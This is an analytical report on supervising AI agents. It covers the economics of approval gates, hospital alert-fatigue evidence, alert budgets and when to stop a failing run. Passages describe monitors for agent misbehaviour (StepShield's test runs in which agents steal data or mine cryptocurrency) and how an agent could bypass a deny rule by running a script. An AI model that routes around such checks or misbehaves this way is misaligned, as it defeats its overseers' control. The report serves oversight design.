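Suppose one action in 500 is harmful, so p is 0.002, and a harmful one costs $5,000. Each action then carries an expected loss of $10. Asking costs $1, which is 36 seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If the engineer catches 13.6% of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, asking saves an average of $1.36 per action, more than it costs. If the catch rate falls to 5%, it saves 50 cents, less than it costs. The break-even catch rate is 10%.

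An automated reviewer with a catch rate of 89% would save $8.90 per action. Adding a person to approve everything it allows would save only 6 cents more per action, based on Anthropic's study, in which people caught just six commands that the reviewer had missed, or 0.57% of the total. At those rates, the loss would have to be about $88,000 before the person's review was worth $1.

Better prompts change both s and c. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the full consequence display raised the catch rate to 75.8%, from 45.0% with the short description, but took 17 seconds longer. With an expected loss of $10, the full display saves another $3.08 and takes 47 cents' worth of extra time. The gain would be smaller if people are less alert in ordinary work, and extra refusals of harmless actions would offset some of it.

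The rule treats each gate separately, but the gates draw on the same person's attention. Suppose 50 routine prompts reduce the catch rate at a later, more important gate from 17% to 5%. If the action at that gate carries an expected loss of $150, the routine prompts add $18 to the expected loss after review, in addition to the time spent answering them.

The rule also requires a value for L, and some losses can't sensibly be given one. For an action that can't be undone, such as sending out patient records, it is safer to remove the agent's access or require approval every time.

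### The gate before the live deletion

In the customer database run, the wrong deletions and emails together cost $7,680 if someone notices them after 24 hours. If the query has a 2% chance of selecting the wrong customers, the expected loss is $153.60. The table compares three versions of the gate before step 23, using illustrative catch rates.

| What the gate shows | Cost of asking | Catch rate | Loss prevented | Net benefit |
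|---|---|---|---|---|
| The command to delete 500 records | $1.00 | 2% | $3.07 | $2.07 |
| The command and the total of 3,000 | $1.50 | 5% | $7.68 | $6.18 |
| The selected customers, with their last payments | $5.00 | 60% | $92.16 | $87.16 |

Even the least effective approval check is worth having because the possible loss is so large, but it would still miss 98% of wrong deletions. A three-minute look through the payment dates is far more valuable than a quick approval.

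An automated reviewer is a poor substitute for human approval here. Claude Code's reviewer might block the deletion as a drastic change to live data, or allow it because the user asked to remove inactive customers. Either way, its decision wouldn't account for the 400 paying customers, because it wouldn't have the query results. If it blocked the deletion and the agent asked the user, the user might confirm the original request. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

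One approval can cover all six batches, because a person who has accepted the list would probably accept it each time. The approval should apply only to those 3,000 records, and the software should require a new approval if the list changes. Before step 29, the software can check that the emails go to the same 3,000 people, so a person only has to approve the text. The company then needs two human approvals for 16 live actions.

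Instructing the agent to wait for approval is not enough. Claude Code's reviewer blocks actions if the user has written something like "wait until I review", but Anthropic warns that the software may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation. A rule that matches the deletion command is more reliable, though the agent could still delete the records through a script. Database permissions are the strongest safeguard. The agent's account has no permission to delete by default, and approving the list gives it temporary permission to delete only those records.

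## Keeping alerts few enough to be read

The gate before the live deletion protects the 400 paying customers only if someone reads what it shows. Hospitals have the same problem with drug alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and may show an alert asking the doctor to reconsider, for example because two of the patient's drugs interact. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts, and researchers have studied why for more than 20 years.

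### How hospital alerts interrupt

| Type | What happens | Where it appears | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | A message appears and work continues | Beside the chart or the order | An entry in the agent's log |
| Interruptive alert | A window opens, and the doctor must dismiss it or change the order | On opening the chart, selecting a drug or signing the order | An approval gate |
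| Hard stop | The software refuses the order | On selecting a drug or signing the order | A deny rule |

The timing of an alert matters as well as its type. Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else. An alert at signing appears after the doctor has chosen the drug and dose, when they may be signing several orders at once.

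People act on interruptive alerts far more often than on passive ones. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (2025), a randomised trial, compared interruptive and passive versions of a prompt to assess a patient's suicide risk. Clinicians decided to screen 18 times as often with the interruptive version. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital used stronger alerts for more serious problems, which probably explains some of the difference.

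### Justified overrides and missed dangers

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, meaning they went ahead with the order despite the alert. Two newer papers report rates within this range. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a review, puts the rate in intensive care at about 90%. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at one teaching hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe.

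Most of these overrides seem reasonable. In the intensive care review, 84% were judged appropriate. Doctors override about 90 of every 100 alerts, so about 14 of those overrides are questionable. At the teaching hospital, pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, doctors most often overrode the alert because they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

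The rate at which people override alerts can't show how many dangers they miss. Someone has to judge the individual cases to find that out. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* did this and found that one alert in 11 justified action that the doctor hadn't taken. Similarly, the approval rate for an agent's requests can't show how many dangerous requests people approve.

The potential drug interactions that alerts warn about also rarely harm patients. Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, reviewed over 2,000 patient charts from before and after five Australian hospitals introduced electronic records. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 (one in 186) harmed a patient. Two of the hospitals introduced interaction alerts and three did not, and the alerts made no significant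 difference to harm.

Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients and reached a similar conclusion. Alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase. Anyone who adds an approval gate should still expect to have to show that it prevents harm.

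### What happens when hospitals change their alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York City. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra one they received per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

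A 30% drop is large enough that an extra reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, close to the typical figures in the study. That is 0.60 accepted per visit. With four reminders the acceptance rate falls to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, and with five it falls to 9.8%, or 0.49. This assumes the extra reminders cause the drop. The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who received more reminders may have received less useful ones.

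About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Once clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. An agent that asks again about something a person has already decided is likely to get the same answer, with less thought behind it.

Ranking alerts by severity seems to make people more likely to comply with them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the other did not. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the first and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but doctors at the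 first hospital could not override those. The moderately severe alerts are a fairer test because doctors could override them at both hospitals, and the figures were again 29% and 10%. Other differences between the hospitals could account for part of the gap.

Hard stops have their own danger. In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested one for orders that combined warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop" because a doctor could still get the order through by a deliberately inconvenient route. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the usual intervention by a pharmacist. The desired response was for the doctor not to reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened 57.2% of the time with the nearly hard stop, compared with 13.5% in the other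 group.

The university's review board at first rejected the study because it thought the new alert would so obviously work that withholding it from one group would be unethical. It later ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received one of the drugs late, though none came to harm. Because outright blocks can cause such delays, anyone who uses them on an agent's actions should provide a quick way to make exceptions and record what the blocks delay.

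Recent studies have tried removing alerts:

- *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) describes a hospital that made a reminder about paused drugs passive. Clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 in six months. The typical pause lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, a difference that could easily be chance.
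- In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), a hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, with no significant change in prescribing. In the accompanying survey, 76% of doctors found alerts helpful, but 55% admitted dismissing them unread.
- The intensive care review describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which doctors saw alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The use of those combinations fell by 12–14%. Some units had shown no interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may have come from having alerts at all.

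The two 2025 studies compared periods before and after a change, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected the results. The studies show only that the removed alerts did little good. Neither tested whether doctors then read the remaining alerts more carefully, which is the main reason to remove alerts.

### Why people stop reading alerts

Habituation is a declining response to something a person sees repeatedly. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas of the brain dropped sharply the second time a person saw the same warning. It declined more slowly when the warning's appearance changed.

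Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing apps on their phones increasingly ignored warnings about what the apps could access. Those who saw warnings with a changing design ignored them less.

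The hospital evidence for habituation is weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one. That one was for flu vaccines, and responses may have declined because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine. They cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, especially among clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year.

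False alarms give people a reason to stop responding. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may respond to alarms about as often as they find them useful, so someone who finds 10% of alarms useful comes to act on about 10% of them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms that could have signalled a patient getting worse, and some switched alarms off.

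Removing false alarms can lower the override rate without restoring trust in the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital withdrew irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. Suppose the hospital removed 50 of every 100 alerts, all of which pharmacists would have overridden. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, even if they read them no more carefully than before.

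People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff screen luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. When tools were rare, people stopped looking too soon. Reading a command isn't the same as searching an image, but dangerous actions are often rarer than one in 100.

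Any of these causes could explain why testers in Anthropic's study caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but 5% after 50 prompts. Changing a prompt's appearance addresses only habituation. Cutting false alarms should also help with trust and rarity, because a larger share of the remaining requests will be dangerous.

### How rarity makes most alerts false

A short formula gives the effect of rarity for any filter. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, s the filter's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. The share of its alerts that are true is

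ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, two of them dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of dangerous actions with a 5% false alarm rate. On average, it flags 1.8 dangerous actions and 49.9 of the 998 harmless ones, so about 3.5% of its alerts are true. The table repeats the calculation for lower false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | All alerts | Share that are true |
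|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.9 | 51.7 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 10.0 | 11.8 | 15% |
| 0.4% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 64% |

A better catch rate would hardly raise the share of alerts that are true. Even if the first filter caught every dangerous action, only 3.9% of its alerts would be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, the rate for Anthropic's two-stage reviewer, would cut the number of alerts a person reads for each real danger from 29 to about three.

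Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more dangers, but the trade can still be worthwhile. Suppose a stricter filter flags 70% of dangerous actions instead of 90%, with a 0.4% false alarm rate. To stop as many dangers as before, the person reviewing its alerts has to catch a share of the flagged dangers that is 90/70, or about 1.29, times as large. If they would stop 30% of the dangers among 52 alerts, they would have to stop 39% of those among five or six.

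### Why asking more often can be less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a capacity C. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a danger by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. For request number n, the chance is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

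Turan labelled 125 coding actions as safe, needing approval or too dangerous to run, and deliberately included many hard cases. A language model and a set of fixed rules scored each action's risk, and any action above a chosen score went to the reviewer. The scores separated safe from dangerous actions so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant sending the reviewer nearly every safe one too. With a perfect reviewer, sending almost everything also gave the lowest total penalty, because Turan counted a serious miss as 50 times worse than a false alarm.

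Adding fatigue changed the answer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These percentages don't apply to everyday work, because 83 of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval. But the same formula also works for the 1,000 actions with two dangers. The next table assumes a capacity of 25, a filter with a 90% catch rate and dangers that are equally likely to appear anywhere in the sequence.

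| What the person reviews | Requests | Average chance of stopping a danger they see | Dangers stopped, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 0 |
| Alerts, with 0.4% false alarms | 6 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Alerts, with 5% false alarms | 52 | 85% | 1.5 |
| Every action | 1,000 | 24% | 0.5 |

Sending the person everything does better than no review but much worse than either filter. Turan says this pattern follows from the assumed formula, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. The assumption that a fresh reviewer misses nothing is too generous. The formula also doesn't account for rest, although Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovers overnight.

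The evidence from people is mixed. The fall in accepted reminders at the clinics Ancker and colleagues studied fits the model. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. But they note that van der Sijs and colleagues found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden. It is reasonable to believe that a reviewer has a limit, but not to assume that it is 25.

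Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might differ less or more. A company can't measure false alarms until it has agreed on which actions it wants to stop.

### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

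Hospital alerts resemble approval requests in the ways that most affect attention. Both rarely involve a harmful action, and a busy expert can dismiss each one with a click. There is good reason to expect the same decline in careful reading of approval requests.

However, doctors override alerts for different reasons than people approve an agent's commands. A doctor who overrides an alert chose the drug and often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, while a person who approves a command didn't choose it and may know only what the prompt says about it. The finding that 84% of overrides in intensive care are appropriate therefore isn't evidence that approvals are appropriate too.

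Blocking an agent's action usually does less harm than blocking a drug order. A patient may need the drug today, but a software update can often wait an hour. An agent can also look for a safer route when someone refuses its request. Hard stops therefore suit agents better than hospitals in most cases, although delay can also be harmful when an agent is repairing a failed payment system.

An agent's owner can also make many approval requests unnecessary by confining the agent to a sandbox or a copy of the data. A hospital can't test a drug combination on a copy of the patient, so a long stream of approval requests is harder to excuse than a long stream of drug alerts.

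### Setting an alert budget

An alert budget is a limit on how many requests one person has to answer in a day. The steps below combine advice for hospitals with the arithmetic above.

1. Count the current requests. ACP's *Lessening EHR burden through alert, message settings* (2025), from the American College of Physicians, recommends starting with how often each alert appears and what people do in response. For an agent, record the type of request, the answer and the time taken over two weeks.

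2. Set the limit from the time available. If an engineer can spend 15 minutes a day on requests and needs 90 seconds to read one properly, the limit is 10. It applies to the person, so someone who supervises five agents still has 10 requests in total.

3. Spend the budget where the expected loss is greatest. Hospital staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) wanted alerts to interrupt them in proportion to how critical the matter was.

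4. Find another treatment for everything else. AMIA's *Best Practices for Medication Alerts*, from the American Medical Informatics Association, suggests removing, editing or demoting alerts that people often override and that have little value. An agent's routine actions can run in a sandbox, go to an automated reviewer or appear in a log.

5. Combine repeats. One request can cover a batch of identical actions, and a refusal should hold for the rest of the run unless the person changes their mind.

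6. Decide what happens when the budget runs out. The agent can wait, or a second person can take over. It should not go ahead without approval, because a busy day would then switch the gate off.

7. Review the budget every month. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises tracking response times, the reasons for overrides and any later harm, as well as the override rate. AMIA also recommends letting staff report unnecessary alerts. Seeded tests, which plant known dangers among the requests, can show whether people still catch them.

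The table applies these steps to one engineer with a limit of 10. The figures are illustrative.

| Request | Per day now | Refused last month | New treatment | Per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 30 | 0 | Run in a sandbox without asking | 0 |
| Install a software package | 12 | 1 | Automated reviewer decides first | 1 |
| Upload code to a shared project | 6 | 4 | One request per batch | 2 |
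| Delete live records or email customers | 2 | 3 | Ask every time and show who is affected | 2 |

The number of refusals alone shouldn't decide how an action is handled. Even if the engineer had refused none of last month's live deletions, they should still require approval, because one wrong deletion could cost thousands of dollars. Test runs can go ahead without approval because the sandbox limits the damage a bad one could do. The engineer now answers five requests a day instead of 50, which leaves five of the daily budget of ten for actions that nobody anticipated.

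## Deciding whether to stop a run that looks wrong

Someone who sees an agent make a mistake during a run can stop it or let it continue. Stopping it limits the damage, but the person then has to read what happened, correct the agent and restart it, when the agent might have fixed the mistake without help. Waiting does little harm if the agent recovers. If it doesn't, the person still has to stop it and also deal with whatever it did in the meantime.

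### How often agents correct themselves

An agent self-recovers when it corrects its own error by continuing to work, without outside help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake one step later, and three steps after that it reopened the airline's site and resumed the search.

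| Tasks | Errors | Share recovered | Median steps to recover | Longest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1,202 | 54.8% | 2 | 78 steps |
| Web | 201 | 32.8% | 3 | 48 steps |

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The web tasks used GPT-5 with different software around it, so the lower recovery rate there may have little to do with the tasks being on the web. All these agents date from 2025 and early 2026. Current agents probably recover more often from the same errors, but the errors they still make may be harder to fix.

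The longer an agent goes without recovering from an error, the less likely it is to recover at all. Out of every 100 desktop errors, agents never recovered from 45.2. At least half of the other 54.8 recoveries took two steps or fewer, so at most 27.4 came later. An agent that hasn't recovered after two steps therefore has at most a 38% chance of recovering, which is 27.4 / (27.4 + 45.2). The same calculation for web tasks gives at most 20% after three steps. Both figures assume that the recoveries Duan and colleagues couldn't time took about as long as the others.

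A run may still fail after the agent recovers from an error. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18% of those in which they recovered from some, about the same as the 21% they completed when they recovered from none. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. They may have learned from the first error, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

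An agent can correct a misplaced "SEA" because the screen shows where the text went, but nothing in the customer database run shows the agent that 400 of the people it selected are paying customers. A person who notices a mistake like that should assume the agent has almost no chance of recovering, whatever the average recovery rate for other errors.

### A rule for waiting

Let C be the cost of stopping, including the person's time and the work the agent loses. Let p be the probability that the agent recovers, and D the damage that waiting adds if it doesn't. Stopping now costs C. Waiting costs nothing if the agent recovers and C + D if it doesn't, because the person then has to stop it anyway. The expected cost of waiting is therefore (1 − p)(C + D), and stopping is cheaper when

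p < D / (C + D)

If the added damage equals the loss from stopping (D = C), the threshold is 1/2, so the person should stop the agent when recovery is less likely than not. If the damage is ten times that loss (D = 10C), the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

When D = C, an average desktop error justifies waiting, because the 54.8% chance of recovery is just above the threshold. If the agent hasn't recovered after two steps, its chance of recovery is at most 38%, which justifies stopping it if further waiting would still add damage equal to C. An average web error justifies stopping the agent immediately. When D = 10C, the person should stop the agent in every case, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from only 65.9% of its errors.

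The rule applies only when recovery prevents the damage, but an agent may recover too late, for example after it has sent a batch of emails. If waiting adds a loss of D whether or not the agent recovers, the expected loss from waiting is D + (1 − p)C, and stopping is better when p < D/C. When D is greater than C, the person should stop the agent however likely it is to recover.

Two moments in the customer database run show how much the answer can vary. Suppose a stop costs $10, for six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

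- The agent's query fails with an error message on the copy of the database. Waiting for three more steps takes 30 seconds of the engineer's time, or $0.83. The threshold is 0.83 / 10.83, or 8%, so the engineer should wait unless recovery is very unlikely.
- The engineer recognises a paying customer among the people the agent has just emailed. The next batch would reach about 40 more. In the earlier example, 400 wrong emails cost $6,900 if someone noticed them after 24 hours, or about $690 per batch. Recovery wouldn't recall the emails, so the engineer should stop the agent at once.

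Both calculations assume that a stop takes effect in time. They also treat C as fixed, although a person can often reduce it. If the software can pause the agent and resume it without losing work, C may be only a minute of reading, so it makes sense to pause much more readily.

### What a prediction of recovery is worth

Software can estimate p for a particular error. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that learns from past errors and their outcomes. It uses the task's goal and up to five steps ending at the error, including any screenshots. It combines the patterns it has learned with a language model's judgement.

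On 238 test errors, ReCoF correctly predicted whether the agent would recover 74% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for Kimi K2.5. Always predicting recovery would have been right 56%, 63% and 67% of the time, respectively, based on counts implied by the published rates. ReCoF identified 75%, 64% and 59% of the errors from which the agents failed to recover.

Whether that is good enough depends on D. The table uses the 120 test errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which recovered from 67 of them. It leaves out the losses from stops that were necessary anyway. The counts for ReCoF are rounded averages.

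| Policy | Needless stops | Errors wrongly left to run | Cost if D = C | Cost if D = 10C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 53 | 53C | 530C |
| Always stop | 67 | 0 | 67C | 67C |
| Follow the prediction | 18 | 13 | 31C | 148C |

When the stakes are low, following the prediction clearly does the least damage overall. Stopping every time is better when waiting does ten times as much damage as stopping. Adjusting the predictor to recommend stopping more often would narrow the difference between the two policies in that case.

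The researchers also told ReCoF which step contained the error, but a real monitor would have to find the error first. They didn't stop any runs, so their results can't show whether outside help would have rescued the ones that failed.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

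Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but through some form of active monitoring instead of approving each action. There are other ways to explain the figures, but if Anthropic is right, the change is encouraging, because it would mean that people stop approving routine actions and still catch the serious problems.

Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the increased use of automatic approval. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one when asked, but users on automatic approval have to interrupt. If both kinds of session contain similar numbers of turns, this would explain the whole rise only if users interrupted about 1% of turns with manual approval and 21% with automatic approval. (With 20% of sessions on automatic approval, that gives 5% overall, and with 40% it gives 9%.) Such a large difference seems unlikely, so something else probably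 contributed.

Active monitoring is one possible explanation. Another, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. The approval data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared had averaged about five sessions a day. Such heavy users may also have supervised agents differently from the beginning.

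The reasons for interrupting are also only partial evidence of active monitoring. The most common reason, supplying missing context or a correction, does suggest that the user was following the work. But some interruptions did not involve catching a mistake. In 7% of cases the user had received enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements.

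The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They left about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the study can't show how many of those contained a problem they missed. Anthropic has noted that people may also switch off approval just to escape the constant requests. In a separate sample of agents built by Anthropic's customers, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

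The study is good evidence that many experienced users watch at least some of the time, but it isn't evidence that they watch closely enough to catch a dangerous action. Its approval figures also predate Anthropic's switch to automated review as the default.

### Why people disagree about the right moment

Training people or software to stop agents at the right moment requires examples of when to intervene. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) asked three trained annotators to mark where someone should have intervened in a coding agent's 56-action run. They worked separately with the same written instructions, which told them to treat intervention as the exception.

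The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was marked by all three, and only six were marked by two. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.047. The annotators also disagreed about whether the agent should pause, reconsider its approach or clarify what it was confused about. One of them had first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again with clearer instructions.

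The exact figure means little because it comes from one run and three people. The agent eventually fixed the bug after a long struggle, so it's possible that nobody needed to intervene. People would probably agree more about an agent about to delete a live database. But when an agent is only struggling, a company shouldn't assume that two supervisors will step in at the same point. It can reduce the disagreement by listing the specific events that call for a stop.

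People also differ in when and how they intervene. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with an agent. Some almost never intervened. Some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, some repeatedly took over and handed control back, and others made short, early corrections. Participants intervened to fix errors, to get past pages the agent couldn't handle and to express preferences they hadn't thought of earlier, such as a brand of toothpaste. Some stopped the agent before anything had gone wrong, especially on tasks where it had made mistakes before.

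The researchers then trained models to predict when a user would step in. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention. Unlike that rule, it identified some interventions, but its F1 score for them, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false predictions, was only 0.30. Users rated an agent with this kind of prediction 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent, but 12 of the 16 people who rated the new agent had never used the earlier one, so the ratings come largely from different people. A model that predicts when users step in also doesn't necessarily identify when they should.

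Language models seem to intervene too early when they choose the moment themselves. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), models and people watched a simulated student work through 30 brain teasers. The models stepped in on 94% of attempts, on average 24% of the way through, while people stepped in on 74%, on average 74% of the way through. On problems the student would have solved alone, the models intervened 72% of the time and people 37%. When the models could see the full attempt and that its answer was right, they never intervened on those problems.

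The tutoring results suggest that an automated supervisor may stop many runs that would have recovered, because it can't yet tell which ones will. But a good tutor may have reasons to hold back that an agent's supervisor doesn't.

### Automatic stop triggers

The simplest trigger for stopping a run is a limit on its length. Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, describes a system that used to end runs at 12 steps, on the assumption that long runs were failing. Deng switched the limit off after finding that runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for all 347 runs. But in 2,000 runs by a different coding agent, failed runs averaged 30.1 steps and successful runs averaged 16.0. A length limit can still cap spending, but it is a poor way to detect a failing run, because a limit that works for one agent may be useless for another.

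Repetition is more informative. In those 2,000 runs, four edits in a row without a test appeared about six times as often in failed runs as in successful ones, though the failed runs were also almost twice as long. Four tests in a row without an edit never appeared in a successful run. When Deng's system detects patterns like these, it adds a warning to the agent's instructions, such as advice to try another approach, and the agent keeps working. A warning disrupts the run much less than stopping it, so false alarms matter less.

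A trigger can also use a score that builds up over the run. Modgil tested software that modelled an agent's "frustration" and called for intervention when the score passed a threshold. In all five runs tested, the score passed the threshold between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it, so the triggers fired on 39–83% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents showing no sign of recovery, but withdrew that explanation in an October 2026 correction. The part of the software that should have lowered the score over time never ran, and none of the software's rules could register recovery. The firing rates and the disagreement among annotators still stand, but the result reflects a fault in the software rather than how agents behave. Anyone building such a score should check that it can fall during a run before using it to trigger interventions.

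Other monitors examine each action as the agent proposes it. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, argue that the usual accuracy figures hide whether an alert comes in time to help. They propose three measures:

- Early intervention rate: among the harmful runs that a monitor flags, the share it flags at the first harmful step or within three steps afterwards.
- Intervention gap: the average number of steps from the first harmful step to the alert. A negative number means that alerts tend to come before anything has gone wrong.
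- Tokens saved: the share of the agent's output after it goes wrong, measured in units of text, that an alert stops from taking effect.

They tested several monitors on 108 harmful runs and 108 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 steps |
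| A language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 steps |

The text-matching rules flagged most of the harmful runs, but their timing was no better than chance, since alerts at random steps would have scored 0.24. They mostly flagged harmless commands that came before the harmful one. The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, did far better, and its timely alerts saved 91.2% of tokens.

Even an early alert can be too late for a live system. If an alert came three steps after the first deletion in the customer database run, the agent would already have deleted 1,500 records, including 200 that belonged to paying customers. Language models wrote the test runs to contain deliberate misbehaviour, such as stealing data or mining cryptocurrency. A monitor that recognises this kind of behaviour may still miss a mistake such as a bad definition of "inactive".

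False alarms limit what such a monitor should do on its own. If 8.1% of runs are harmful, as in the study's larger collection, about 60% of the language model's alerts are correct. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct. An alert is a good reason to look at a run, but when harm is that rare, automatic stops would mostly interrupt harmless work.

Automatic intervention can still help when it causes little disruption. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), a monitor restarted a multi-agent game when it detected trouble. The restart raised success rates by up to 10 percentage points, and a second restart added less. Restarting a game loses little work, which isn't true of most business tasks.

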